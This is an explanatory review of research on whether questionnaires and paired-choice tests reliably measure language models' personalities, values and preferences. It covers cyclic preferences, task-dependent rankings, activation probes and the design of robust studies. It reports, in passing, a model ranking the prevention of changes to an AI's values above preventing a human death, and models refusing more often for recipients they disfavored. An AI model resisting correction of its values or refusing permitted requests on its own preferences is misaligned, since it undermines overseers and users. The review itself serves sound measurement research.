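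The excess persisted when they analysed each version of the instructions and each order separately. For the moral choices, the typical excess ranged from 0.026 for GPT-OSS to 0.092 for OLMo 3 7B. This doesn't rule out format as the cause, because fixing the order doesn't remove position bias. Suppose items 1, 2 and 3 have utilities of 0, 1 and 2, the lower-numbered item always comes first, and the bias towards the first option is 1.5. The log-odds then favour 1 over 2 by 0.5, 2 over 3 by 0.5, and 3 over 1 by 0.5. The choices form a cycle even though the model has a single ranking and a constant bias.

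The main analysis combines both orders equally, which cancels a constant position bias, but it also mixes the four versions of the instructions. A cleaner test would use one version and average the two orders. Letter labels are another possible cause. The published procedure draws two random letters for each pair and uses the same two for all of that pair's questions. If the experiments followed this procedure, a preference for certain letters would bias the answers to different pairs in different directions within each fixed order.

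The test also assumes that every item is equally noisy, whereas the Thurstonian model lets the variance differ. Suppose three outcomes have means of 1, 0 and −0.2 and variances of 0.5, 0.5 and 8.5. The first beats the second with probability 0.84, and the second beats the third with probability 0.53, but the first beats the third with probability 0.66. This violates the condition even though there is just one ranking. But unequal noise can't explain a cycle of majority choices like the one with the athlete, because the outcome with the higher mean always wins more often than it loses.

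Chawla and colleagues propose that a model contains several internally consistent rankings and draws on a different one from answer to answer. Combining them can produce circular preferences, as majority voting can even when each voter's views are consistent. A statistical model with up to five rankings often predicted held-out choices better than one with a single ranking, especially for the moral dilemmas and the half-lives. But the number of rankings needed to describe a language model's choices doesn't closely track how inconsistent those choices are. Google's Gemma 4 31B needed only one ranking for the moral dilemmas, although its excess shortfall of 0.033 was larger than that of GPT-OSS, which needed nearly four.

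Inconsistent choices also occurred on the factual questions, so they don't necessarily indicate conflicting values. DeepSeek-R1 14B ranked Denver third by population in two of its estimated rankings and 41st in the main one. Denver's true rank among US cities is 19th. The researchers attribute such cases to persistent confusion about particular items. On city populations, Qwen 3.6 35B had almost no excess inconsistency (0.0002), whereas OLMo 3 7B had 0.063. A model's consistency may therefore depend on whether it knows the answer, and a moral dilemma may resemble a question whose answer it doesn't know.

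These results don't necessarily conflict with the low rate of circular preferences among the largest models in the utility study. Chawla and colleagues tested smaller models, and their items were more alike, which makes ranking harder. For example, two pedestrians are harder to rank than a kayak and an asteroid impact.

### Preferences that change with the task

Most checks of forced choices change the wording or layout of the question. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, June 2026) changed the task around it. Five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3 70B, made over 1.2 million choices, either in answer to a plain question or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script. They could reason briefly before each choice.

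The first experiment asked the models to compare 15 countries on six qualities, such as which has "better vibes" or a higher life expectancy. For each model and quality, the researchers tested whether the choices differed between each pair of tasks. They did in 37% of the 300 comparisons. To see how this compares with smaller changes, they repeated the experiment on Llama 3.3 70B with paraphrased questions and different temperatures:

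| Change, Llama 3.3 70B | Significant comparisons | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Writing task | 22 of 60 | 37% |
| Paraphrase | 3 of 30 | 10% |
| Temperature | 8 of 150 | 5% |

The share for temperature was about what a 5% significance threshold would produce by chance, so temperature had no detectable effect. The contrast between task and paraphrase is clear, although these shares measure how often an effect was detectable, not how large it was. The test excluded choices that changed with the order of the options, about a fifth of the total, so order effects can't explain the contrast.

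All five models favored richer countries in the "Global North" more than their average over the five tasks when answering the plain question, and favored countries in the "Global South" more than average when writing the video script. A study that uses only the plain question would therefore overestimate how strongly these models favor the North in other tasks.

The second experiment repeated the utility study with 50 outcomes. The overall ranking was similar across tasks, with an average rank correlation of 0.96, but 61% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two tasks. World events such as nuclear war changed rank least, and outcomes involving animals and human lives changed most. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI's values above preventing one death for six of the seven world regions. It did so for two regions when writing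 a video script and for none in the other three tasks.

Exchange rates between outcomes were less stable than the ranking. Trhlik and colleagues calculated each rate by dividing one outcome's utility by another's, then compared the largest and smallest rates across the five tasks. The largest was a median of 2.47 times the smallest, ranging from 1.69 times for Llama 3.1 8B to 3.68 times for Claude. Between two tasks, the rates typically differed by a factor of 1.55.

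This exchange rate differs from the one in the original study, which used curves for different quantities. The ratio also depends on setting the utility of "no change" to zero, and it can change greatly when the utility of the outcome in the denominator is close to zero. That probably explains some of the most extreme shifts, which exceeded a factor of 38 for one pair in twenty. The median is less affected, and it supports the view that the size of a preference is harder to measure than its direction.

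A new writing task gives the model a different audience and purpose, so it is not a format change. A model might choose differently in a Reddit post because it is predicting what the user wants to publish, as a ghostwriter would. Trhlik and colleagues don't try to separate this from a change in the model's own preferences, so their results don't show that the original measurements were wrong. The results do show that a preference measured with a plain question may not carry over to ordinary use.

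### What do the laboratories report?

Some developers now publish preference tests in *system cards*, which describe a new model and its safety tests. Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview covers which tasks the model prefers and how it trades off its own welfare against the values it was trained to have. According to *Task Preferences*, an online summary, Anthropic compared 3,600 artificial tasks in pairs. The best predictors of Claude's choices were how helpful, harmless and difficult the tasks were. Mythos Preview favored difficult tasks more than any other model tested.

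Such a pattern makes random choices unlikely, but it doesn't show that the choices would stay the same in another format. Trhlik and colleagues report that in a test described in the same card, pairwise preferences shifted substantially depending on who asked and how. They add that the test covered only one family of models and a narrow scenario about model welfare.

*Do LLMs have stable preferences*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tested GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 with a method similar to that of an earlier Anthropic test of task preferences. The models rated tasks differently depending on whether they answered freely or in a fixed structure. The ratings were still somewhat coherent, because the rating of two tasks in a row correlated with the sum of their separate ratings.

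## If the answers are fragile, does the model still have a character?

If a model's score changes with the format, the model may have no trait to measure, or the test may just be poor. Researchers who accept that the answers are fragile disagree about what this implies about the model.

### Four readings of a fragile score

One reading is that the model has no trait. Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) come close to this view in *The Personality Illusion*, arguing that language models, unlike people, lack intrinsic goals and consistent internal states, so their behavior depends more on the prompt than on stable traits.

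Other researchers think models have something stable to measure, but that questionnaires are the wrong tool. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) argue that questionnaires alone cannot capture the values a model acts on, and recommend testing its choices in realistic situations. In *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Ma, Zhang and Weng (2026) want to measure a model's internal state to separate its own dispositions from the roles that prompts bring out.

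The traits could also be real but depend on context. A person may be reserved at work and loud at home, and a friend who knows this can predict both. Trhlik and colleagues found that preferences shift with the writing task, which fits this view. Chawla and colleagues' proposal that a model draws on several rankings fits it too.

On the last reading, trait words describe a character that the model plays. Marks and colleagues take this view of the Assistant, and Shanahan and colleagues give the general account. Shanahan and colleagues call the trained model, the procedure that picks one token after another, and the user interface together the *simulator*. The characters are *simulacra*, which exist only while the simulator runs. Many characters may fit a conversation so far, but only a few are likely. On this reading, a tendency to answer "B" belongs to the simulator, not to the character.

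Shanahan and colleagues add that the simulator doesn't act for itself, although a character it simulates can play someone who does. They concede that this difference starts to look unimportant once the role-play has real effects, for instance through email.

### What makes a description worth keeping

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a way to judge such descriptions without first settling what goes on inside the system. To take the *intentional stance* towards something is to treat it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and to predict that it will do whatever serves those desires. Chess players who assume that a computer wants to protect its queen can predict its next move far better than anyone could from its circuits. For Dennett, if this strategy reliably predicts what a system does, the system has beliefs and desires in the ordinary sense.

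In his 1991 essay *Real Patterns*, Dennett added that a pattern in some data is real if it allows a description shorter than the full list, even if the description leaves some errors to correct. Suppose a model makes 100 choices between a cautious and a risky option. A full record takes 100 bits, one for each choice. If the word "cautious" predicts a share p of the choices correctly, the record needs about this many bits per choice:

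$$H = -p \log_2 p - (1 - p) \log_2 (1 - p)$$

If calling the model cautious correctly predicts 90 of its 100 answers, H is 0.47 bits per answer, and the record shrinks to about 47 bits. If it predicts only 60, the record takes 97 bits, so the label hardly shortens it.

A response bias is also a real pattern, and by this standard it is sometimes a better description than a trait. For the "always B" model in the first section, "introverted" fits the answers in only one option order, while "answers B" fits them in both.

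Shanahan discusses Dennett's theory in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024) and notes that the role-play account makes it fairly safe to use human terms for a model. But if every answer that doesn't fit the character counts as a fault in the machinery, no answer could count against the character. The account is testable only if researchers specify in advance which failures they expect.

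| Reading | Effect of changing only the format | Behavior outside the questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| No trait | Answers change in every kind of test | Follows the prompt, with no stable pattern |
| Questionnaire misses the trait | Questionnaire answers change, but better measures hold | Better measures agree with each other and predict behavior |
| Traits depend on context | Little effect, because the situation is the same | Changes with the task or audience, in a repeatable way |
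| A character being played | Slips unrelated to the character, mostly where it has no firm view | A new role changes many answers together |

The earlier results fit the context reading least well, because a reversed scale or an extra space isn't a new situation in any useful sense. Someone who holds this reading has to explain those shifts as measurement error. Wong and colleagues found that two small models choose an answer's text before they look up its letter. This suggests a possible mechanism for the role-play reading, since a mistake in the lookup would change the recorded answer without changing the character's opinion.

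### Do questionnaire profiles carry over to everyday replies?

Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, compared eight open models' self-descriptions with the replies they were likely to give to everyday requests. They used a long and a short questionnaire for the Big Five traits, and a long and a short one for ten basic values, such as benevolence, power and security. They gave each questionnaire with the answer scale in both directions and averaged the scores.

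For the everyday requests, Song, Choi and colleagues used 104 real queries from chatbot conversations and advice forums, each with five ready-made replies. In an earlier study, 681 people had rated how well the replies matched their own thinking and filled in questionnaires. A reply counted as benevolent if people with higher benevolence scores tended to identify with it. The researchers computed the probability that each model gave to every reply, then ranked the values and traits by the average log-probability of their replies.

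The table shows how well the rankings agreed, as an average correlation over the eight models.

| Rankings compared | Values | Big Five |
|---|---|---|
| Long and short questionnaire | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Everyday replies and long questionnaire | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| Everyday replies and short questionnaire | 0.28 | 0.11 |

High agreement is to be expected in the first row because the short questionnaires are largely abridged versions of the long ones. Even allowing for that, the gap is large, and two models had clearly negative correlations for the Big Five. People's questionnaire answers did predict which replies they would identify with.

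Answers to items about the same trait or value were also consistent only in the questionnaires. The trait or value an item was about explained roughly half of the variation in a model's questionnaire answers (0.49 for the Big Five and 0.53 for values), compared with 0.09 and 0.23 for randomly shuffled labels. For the everyday replies, the real labels explained no more of the variation than shuffled ones.

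The researchers suspected that the models were recognising what the items measured, so they asked the models whether a given item measured a given trait or value. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the models scored 0.69 to 0.83 on average for the questionnaires and 0.09 for the everyday replies. The researchers then rewrote the items to make the trait less obvious. "Is talkative", for example, became a description of someone who keeps a conversation going after others run out of things to say. The share of variation that the labels explained fell from 0.49 to 0.24 for the Big Five. For values it fell from 0.53 to 0.43, a drop that could be due to chance.

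Consistent answers may thus come partly from words like "talkative" rather than from a disposition to talk. Instruction training seems to strengthen this effect. In four models, it raised the share from 0.42 to 0.61 for the original value items but left it at 0.45 for the rewritten ones. The rewritten items also describe narrower behavior and may measure the trait less well, which could explain some of the drop after rewriting.

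The measure based on everyday replies also has a weakness. It adds up the log-probabilities of all the tokens in a reply, so long replies score lower whatever they express. If the average token has a log-probability of −1.5, a reply of 40 tokens scores −60 and one of 50 tokens scores −75. Differences in length and phrasing could hide a real disposition. The rankings still differed after correcting for length, but the models might have dispositions that show only in replies they write themselves. The study is therefore better evidence against the questionnaire profiles than against stable traits in general.

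One result fits poorly with the role-play reading. Song, Choi and colleagues told seven of the models to answer as a member of a demographic group, for example as someone over 80 or someone right-wing. The values measured by the long questionnaire shifted in much the same direction as that group's values do in a European survey, with an average similarity of 0.60 (1 means the same direction and 0 an unrelated one). The probabilities of the everyday replies also shifted, but with an average similarity of −0.03. If the models were playing these characters, they did not do so in ordinary conversation, at least as this method measures it.

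### Do self-descriptions predict behavior?

Han and colleagues gave 12 chat models the Big Five Inventory and a questionnaire about self-regulation, then used tasks from psychology experiments to measure risk-taking, social bias, two kinds of honesty, and sycophancy (a tendency to give in to the user's opinion). In the risk task, a model decided how many of 32 cards to turn over when some carried a penalty. To measure sycophancy, the researchers asked about a moral dilemma, then asked again after a user had taken the opposite view.

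About 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant, compared with the roughly 5% expected by chance at the usual threshold, so the scores may be related to behavior. But only 52% of the significant links went in the direction known from people, where guessing would give 50%. The scores don't mean what they would in a person, and a researcher who reads "agreeable" in the human sense would predict a model's behavior little better than by guessing.

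The share of links between self-description and behavior that ran in the same direction as in humans was 64% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 68% for GPT-4o and 82% for Qwen3-235B, the only model clearly above chance. These figures come from comparing runs of the same model under three system prompts, three temperatures and three repetitions. A model with a perfectly steady trait would get the same score in every run, leaving no variation to compare with its behavior. The figures therefore measure whether a model's self-description and behavior shift together, but not whether its usual self-description fits its usual behavior.

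Han and colleagues also told the models to be agreeable. This strongly raised their agreeableness scores but had little consistent effect on sycophancy.

Preferences measured by paired comparisons have been more stable. *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested five unnamed leading models. The models compared 72 possible donation recipients in pairs, in both orders, and also ranked 36 of them in a single list. The two rankings correlated at 0.91 to 0.92. Going from pairs to a list is a bigger change than most format changes, so this is good evidence of a stable ranking.

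The researchers then started separate conversations in which a user asked for advice:

| Behavior | Correlation with the model's preferences |
|---|---|
| Which of two recipients to donate to | 0.94 to 0.98 |
| How to divide $100,000 | 0.80 to 0.91 |
| Refusing more often for less-preferred recipients | 0.57 to 0.83 |

The first row is the least surprising, since "which do you prefer?" and "which should I donate to?" are nearly the same question. The refusals are more informative, because a preference score predicted how many attempts it took to get an answer even though nobody had told the models to act on their preferences.

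The preferences had much less effect on the quality of the models' work. When models were told that correct answers to reading questions would win money for a recipient, two were slightly more accurate for recipients they preferred, one was slightly less accurate, and two showed no significant link. Preferences had no detectable effect on longer, multi-step tasks. *Value Leakage* (2026), however, found that models' persistence on such a task depended on who would receive the donation. Slama and colleagues measured success instead of persistence, so both results may be right.

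Other studies find similar limits. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), a single ranking for each of seven models predicted 94% of the choices held back for testing, but the models' behavior diverged from these preferences when the outcomes served as incentives. The forum post *Do LLMs Have Desires?* describes a similar test that frames the task as a competition. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) used models' stated preferences to predict how the last round of several games would end. The most consistent errors concerned how much money the model itself would receive.

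This evidence counts against the claim that models have no stable dispositions. A ranking that predicts refusals in separate conversations is a real pattern by Dennett's standard. The pattern is narrow, though, because the ranking predicts the advice a model gives much better than how well the model performs.

The context reading also has support when the context really changes. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026), models were on average more than twice as likely to choose a premium option when the prompt suggested buying for pleasure rather than practical use. Describing the purchase as a special treat instead of a normal purchase raised the rate by 248%, but paying with a gift card instead of a checking account raised it by only 36%. Every model shifted in the same direction as people do. A rule such as "splurges on treats" would predict these choices better than "thrifty" or "extravagant".

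### Are choices steadier than self-descriptions?

Huang, Qin and colleagues compared the two directly. They gave ten models, including GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3, a 40-item questionnaire about the same ten values. They also built 15,000 multiple-choice questions from 3,000 Reddit posts asking for advice. Each question offered four actions, each expressing a different value. In one question, a separated parent learns that their son will meet the other parent's new partner, and the options include insisting on being consulted and proposing a meeting to revisit their agreement.

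The researchers wrote five versions of each prompt and used the *coefficient of variation*, the standard deviation divided by the mean, to measure how much the results varied across them. It was 9.3% for the questionnaire and 2.5% for the choices. This means a standard deviation of 0.37 points for a value with an average rating of 4 on the questionnaire, and a quarter of a percentage point for a value that a model chose 10% of the time.

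This is what we'd expect if the models had stable values that the questionnaire measured badly, but the comparison favors the multiple-choice questions in several ways. Each value appeared in about 6,000 of those questions and only about four questionnaire items. If single answers shifted independently, averaging over 6,000 of them would leave about 1/39 as much variation as averaging over four, so many individual choices could change without moving the totals.

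The questionnaire prompts also differed in more than wording. In one, the model was asked whether a description was "like me", and in another, whether it was "aligned with my approach". In a third, it was told that the test was about Schwartz's basic human values. Salecha and colleagues found that telling GPT-4 about a test changes its answers, so some of the 9.3% may be a reaction to the added information. The percentages also depend on where the scale starts. If the ratings ran from 0 to 5 instead of 1 to 6, the same spread around the same answer would give 12.4%.

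The steadiness of the choices doesn't reveal much about any particular model either, because the ten models' value profiles were almost identical, with correlations of 0.99 to 1.00. Correlations between individual people ranged from −0.79 to 0.98. The average human profile also correlated with the average model profile at 0.99. One explanation is that some actions were better advice than others. If the actions written to express power were usually unattractive, nearly everyone would reject them, and the results would depend more on the options than on the values of whoever was choosing.

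Self-descriptions and choices correlated at 0.32 in the models and 0.41 in the 47 people in the study. A correlation this weak can't show that models have no values unless it also shows that people have none. In another paper called *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) report that the gap between a model's stated values and its choices depends on how researchers ask for them, and they criticise the reliance on forced choices between two options.

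### Can researchers measure a trait inside the model?

If prompts are the problem, researchers could try to bypass the answers. As a model processes text, it represents the text internally as long lists of numbers, called *activations*. Ma and colleagues use them to measure the Big Five in three steps:

1. They prompt the model to show a trait strongly and then to avoid it. Another language model rates the replies from 0 to 100.
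2. They average the activations for each set of replies. The line from the "avoid" average to the "show" average is the trait's direction.
3. They give a neutral prompt and calculate how far along this line its activations lie.

If **v** runs from "avoid" to "show", and **n** runs from "avoid" to "neutral", the position and the final score are:

$$c = \frac{\mathbf{n} \cdot \mathbf{v}}{\mathbf{v} \cdot \mathbf{v}} \qquad\qquad \text{score} = s_{\text{avoid}} + c\,(s_{\text{show}} - s_{\text{avoid}})$$

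Suppose the judge gives the extraverted replies 90 and the introverted ones 10. If the neutral prompt lies 60% of the way along the line from introverted to extraverted, its extraversion score is 10 + 0.6 × 80 = 58.

Ma and colleagues report that these scores are much more stable than questionnaire scores when the wording or the assigned role changes. But the method still depends on prompts to define both ends of the line and the neutral point. Some of the stability may come from the method's design. A model told to be as extraverted as possible will probably get a high rating however the researcher phrases the instruction, and the method limits c to values between 0 and 1. A steady score can still measure the wrong thing, like the stuck bathroom scale in the first section, so researchers would need to show that the score predicts what the model does.

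*Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (Kocielnik, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that it would. The researchers used *activation steering*, which adds a direction to a model's activations as it runs, to test whether the same change affected both self-descriptions and behavior. Four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters filled in two questionnaires and played two risk-taking games, one with cards and one with a balloon that could burst.

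The table shows in how many combinations of method, model and test a direction had a clearly larger effect than random directions did.

| Source of the direction | Self-description | Behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of risk-takers or their personality | 31 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| The model's own choices in a game | weak and inconsistent | 16 of 16 |
| Instructions to take or avoid risks in a game | 24 of 32 | 11 of 16 |

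Steering a model to describe itself as a risk-taker did not make it take risks, even when the steering was stronger. Instructions seemed to affect both self-description and behavior, but mostly through superficial cues such as a preference for larger numbers. With these cues removed, only 32% of the effect on behavior remained. Combining two steering directions could even make a model describe itself as cautious while it played boldly, or the reverse.

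One of the directions that changed only self-descriptions came from a method much like Ma and colleagues', which uses contrasting personas and averages over the model's own replies. A stable score along such a direction might measure how a model talks about itself. But the results come from small models and a single trait, so they don't show that this is true of every trait direction.

The directions that did change behavior aren't evidence of a general taste for risk either. When Kocielnik and colleagues took a direction from one game and applied it to the other, it kept only 7% of its effect, so "turns over many cards" would describe the finding better than "bold".

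Preferences between tasks again look more promising. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* trained probes on the activations of Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B to predict which of two tasks the model would choose. The probes found a direction in the activations that tracked the model's preferences as they changed across prompts and situations. This is better evidence of validity than stability alone, because the measure changes when the model's choices change.

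According to a summary by MATS, a research training programme, different characters largely share this direction. A probe trained on the helpful assistant also predicted the choices of an evil character with roughly opposite preferences. This fits the role-play reading well, since the model seems to use the same machinery to represent different characters' preferences. Finding a stable preference direction therefore doesn't show that the preferences themselves are stable, because they depend on the character.

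### Don't people show order effects too?

Defenders of model surveys can point out that people's answers also depend on how a question is presented. In written surveys, people tend to favor options near the top, but few would conclude from this that people have no opinions.

Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, tested whether models react to the same changes in a survey question as people do. They altered questions from Pew surveys in five ways known to shift human answers, such as reversing the options, removing the middle one, or turning a neutral question into one that invites agreement. They also introduced three kinds of misspelling that people are known to cope with, as in "Ovearll, do you tihnk sicence". Nine models from the Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 families answered each question 50 times.

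No model followed the human pattern for all five biases, and some shifted significantly in the opposite direction. Every model also changed its answers significantly in response to misspellings. Training with human feedback made the Llama 2 models less sensitive to the changes that sway people but more sensitive to misspellings. In 23 of the 29 cases where both the original and trained versions reacted to a misspelling, the trained version reacted more strongly.

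The researchers also checked whether the models' uncertain answers were easier to shift, as people's are, and did not find this pattern. This differs from the results on factual questions, where confident answers were more robust. Uncertainty may work differently on opinion questions, or in these older models. The comparison with people relies on earlier findings, since the researchers did not give the altered questions to a new human sample.

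In a more recent experiment, list order affected models less than it had affected people. For *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (October 2026), Hashemi, Ji and colleagues had 13 models choose four songs to preview from a list of 48 titles. In one condition, each model simulated 1,440 listeners, who each saw the titles in a new random order and had no information about other listeners' choices. Most models chose about equally often from every part of the list. Only Gemma 3 4B and GPT-4o mini showed a preference for the top, and it was modest. People in an older experiment with a similar list showed a much stronger preference.

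The human data come from the Music Lab study of 2006, in which people listened to different songs and decided how many to try. Hashemi and colleagues suggest that people favored songs at the top of the list because reading 48 titles takes effort. The result may not extend to questionnaires, because a five-point scale requires no such effort and, as noted earlier, reversing the options did not change people's results.

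Order effects can also exist when choices are spread evenly across answer positions, because switches in opposite directions cancel out. To find them, the researchers would have to give the same simulated listener the same options in several orders and compare the choices.

People show order effects too, so a single order effect doesn't prove that a model has no opinion. But this similarity doesn't make a model's score valid. Psychologists accept some error in human questionnaires because other evidence links the scores to what people do. For models, that evidence is weak or points in unexpected directions. Response bias also explained most of the differences between the 56 models Meyer and colleagues studied, but few of the differences between people.

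When a pollster gives thousands of people the options in random orders, the order effects largely cancel and the differences in opinion remain. A researcher can't get the same benefit by repeating one prompt to a single model.

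## What checks does a claim about a model's character need?

Repeating one prompt shows only how much a model's answers vary by chance, so a researcher describing a model also has to vary the prompt. Each variation checks for a particular error, and stronger claims need more variations. Suppose a researcher wants to use a 60-item questionnaire to show that one model is more extraverted than another.

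### Designing the questions

The cheapest improvement is to ask each item with the answer scale in both directions and average the results, which cancels a constant preference for one position. This needn't cost more, because the second direction can replace a repeat run. *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) compared the two approaches by having GPT-4 judge which of two chatbot replies was better. Verdicts based on six judgements without balanced orders matched those of human annotators 60.9% of the time, while verdicts based on three judgements with the replies in each order matched 62.5%. Both cost $6.38. For ChatGPT, the figures were 55.6% and 58.7%. The test had only 80 questions, so the gains amount to one to three questions and are weak evidence on their own.

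Averaging over answer orders hides how often the order mattered, so a study should also report the *conflict rate*, the share of questions where swapping the options changes the answer. This rate requires no answer key, so it also works for personality and value items. GPT-4's conflict rate was 46.3% when it compared two closely matched chatbots and 5.0% when one was clearly better. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) found severe position bias mainly in models with fewer than 32 billion parameters. Studies of larger models should still report the conflict rate, because reversing the options changed a tenth of GPT-6.1-sol's answers to hard questions.

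Varying the labels, separators and spacing guards against a result that depends on one unlucky layout. Brucks and Toubia tested every combination of five two-way choices about the prompt, for a total of 32 versions. According to Didenko and colleagues, GPT-4 picked the same option slot up to 91.67% of the time in this experiment, and only averaging over all 32 versions removed the bias. In a design like this, each setting appears in 16 versions, alongside every combination of the other choices, so a researcher can estimate its effect separately.

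Testing with several templates shows whether a result depends on the wording of the instructions. *State of What Art?* (Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) tested up to 16 open models with an average of about 200 paraphrased instructions per task. On one task, the model T0pp ranked first with one paraphrase and ninth with another. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" lowered one small model's performance by 28% on average and raised that of a larger model from the same family by 46%. These models are old, and chance probably explains some of the changes in ranking because each paraphrase was tested on only 100 questions. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) recommends six to ten paraphrases.

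Each item should also have its own prompt, because earlier questions can affect later answers. In *CAPE* (2025), reordering the questions shifted the personality profiles of Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B, but not those of two GPT models.

Balancing forward- and reverse-keyed items cancels a tendency to agree with everything. Meyer and colleagues' untested proposal to reverse the answer scale on only half the items would be most informative if half of each kind of item had the reversed scale. Suppose a model's average agreement with the statements is as follows, after the researcher has converted all the answers so that 5 means strong agreement:

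| Items | Usual scale | Reversed scale |
|---|---|---|
| Forward-keyed | 4.6 | 4.0 |
| Reverse-keyed | 3.6 | 3.0 |

Three comparisons separate the trait from two biases:

- **Trait:** the forward-keyed items average 4.3 and the reverse-keyed ones 3.3. Half the difference puts the model 0.5 above the midpoint for extraversion.
- **Preference for high numbers:** the usual scale averages 4.1 and the reversed one 3.5. Half the difference is 0.3.
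- **Tendency to agree:** the overall average is 3.8, which is 0.8 above the midpoint.

With the usual scale alone, the two biases would appear as a single bias of 1.1.

The design can hide a real trait if a model ignores the reversal and always uses 5 for agreement. Converting its answers would then flip half of them, and the trait would average out to zero. This would be visible in the table, because the high averages would lie on one diagonal and the low ones on the other.

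Researchers should ask the questions both with and without a neutral option. Otherwise they may mistake a forced answer for a preference, as may have happened with GPT-4o's ranking of lives in different countries. If a preference appears only in the forced version, they should limit the claim to situations where the model has to choose.

### Reading the answers and testing behavior

Researchers should let the model write its reply and then score the text, because the first token may not match the final answer. Schelb and colleagues built software that filters out refusals and matches the remaining replies to the answer options. On 484 replies they labelled by hand, a simple rule that counted shared words did this better than a small trained model.

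Asking for answers in JSON lowered the share of replies that the rule couldn't match from 2.0% to 1.2%. But in Mehta's test, a similar request made nearly all of Phi-4's replies unreadable to the scoring software. Researchers should therefore read a sample of replies from each model and template, and report missing answers separately.

Testing models on a realistic task helps researchers avoid mistaking how a model describes itself for how it tends to behave. To test extraversion, a researcher might count how often each model starts new topics in ordinary conversations, and should state beforehand which model is expected to do so more. Didenko and colleagues give two reasons for this step: Kovač's team found correlations below 0.3 between models' stated values and their choices in a donation task, and Shen's team found correlations of about 0.1 to 0.3 between models' values and their ratings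 of matching actions. The task also needs format checks, because position bias can affect a choice between two actions as easily as a questionnaire answer.

Researchers should decide on the analysis before seeing any results, including the templates, how to treat refusals and how large a difference would count. Otherwise, the many possible formats give them many chances to find the result they want. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) cites a study by Baumann and colleagues that used language models to label data. Changing the model or prompt led to wrong conclusions in 31% of hypothesis tests, and someone who chose them deliberately could reverse the direction of 68% of the significant effects. Meyer and colleagues found that a researcher can also manufacture a psychological profile by selecting the items. Schelb and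 colleagues' software keeps the models, prompts and questions in one configuration file, which a researcher could publish in advance.

### Dividing up the variation

*Generalizability theory*, which Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972 for tests of people, estimates how much each part of a study design contributes to the variation in scores. To apply it here, a researcher has several models answer every item with every combination of template and option order, at least twice. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) explains that with a single run, a researcher can't separate chance from a model's particular reaction to one combination of conditions.

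Statistical software then estimates a variance for each source. A template that raises every model's score by the same amount doesn't affect a comparison between models. What matters is how much more it raises some models than others, which is the *interaction* between model and template. If we leave out interactions among three or more factors, the coefficient for comparing models is:

$$G = \frac{\sigma_m^2}{\sigma_m^2 + \dfrac{\sigma_{mi}^2}{n_i} + \dfrac{\sigma_{mt}^2}{n_t} + \dfrac{\sigma_{mo}^2}{n_o} + \dfrac{\sigma_e^2}{n_i\,n_t\,n_o\,n_r}}$$

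Here σ²_m is the variance between models. The next three variances come from the interactions of model with item, template and order, and σ²_e is the remaining variation, including chance. The study uses n_i items, n_t templates, n_o orders and n_r repetitions. G is 1 if the differences between scores come entirely from the models and 0 if none of the differences do. If the study uses every possible order, the order term disappears.

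More repetitions reduce only the last term. A claim about a score's level, such as "this model scores above 4", needs a stricter coefficient, whose denominator also includes the shifts that items, templates and orders cause in all models alike.

### Twenty repeats or four templates?

Suppose the researcher uses the same 60 items in both directions every time, so that only templates and chance can disturb the comparison. The models' true extraversion scores have a standard deviation of 0.3 points. Each template shifts each model by a different amount, also with a standard deviation of 0.3, and so does chance from run to run. All three variances are then 0.09, and the formula becomes:

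$$G = \frac{0.09}{0.09 + \dfrac{0.09}{n_t} + \dfrac{0.09}{n_t\,n_r}}$$

| Templates | Runs of each | Total runs | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.33 |
| **1** | **20** | **20** | **0.49** |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.50 |
| **4** | **1** | **4** | **0.67** |
| 4 | 5 | 20 | 0.77 |
| 20 | 1 | 20 | 0.91 |

Running four templates once each works better than running one template twenty times, and it takes a fifth as many runs. Even two templates work slightly better. If the single template adds 0.3 points to a model's score, repeating it twenty times only measures the inflated score more precisely. No number of repeats would raise G above 0.50.

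*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) describes an extreme case in which a model gave identical scores on both runs. Its reliability was a perfect 1.000, but it would have been the same if the scores had been worthless.

Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, found a large prompt effect in real measurements. Noël used 36 pairs of contrasting prompts to build probes for four sizes of Qwen2.5. The probes were meant to detect, from a model's activations, whether the model registers that it is being tested. With one pair of prompts, G was 0.018. Noël estimated that unlimited test items would raise it to only 0.021, while unlimited prompt pairs would raise it to 0.541. Larger models scored higher with some pairs and lower with others.

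The choice of questions can matter more than the prompt wording. On MMLU, Messing found that the choice of questions accounted for about 80% of the variance in the estimated average accuracy and prompt wording for only 2.7%, so adding questions would help most there. MMLU has correct answers, so this doesn't tell us how much wording matters for personality items, but it is a good reason to run a small pilot study before choosing a design.

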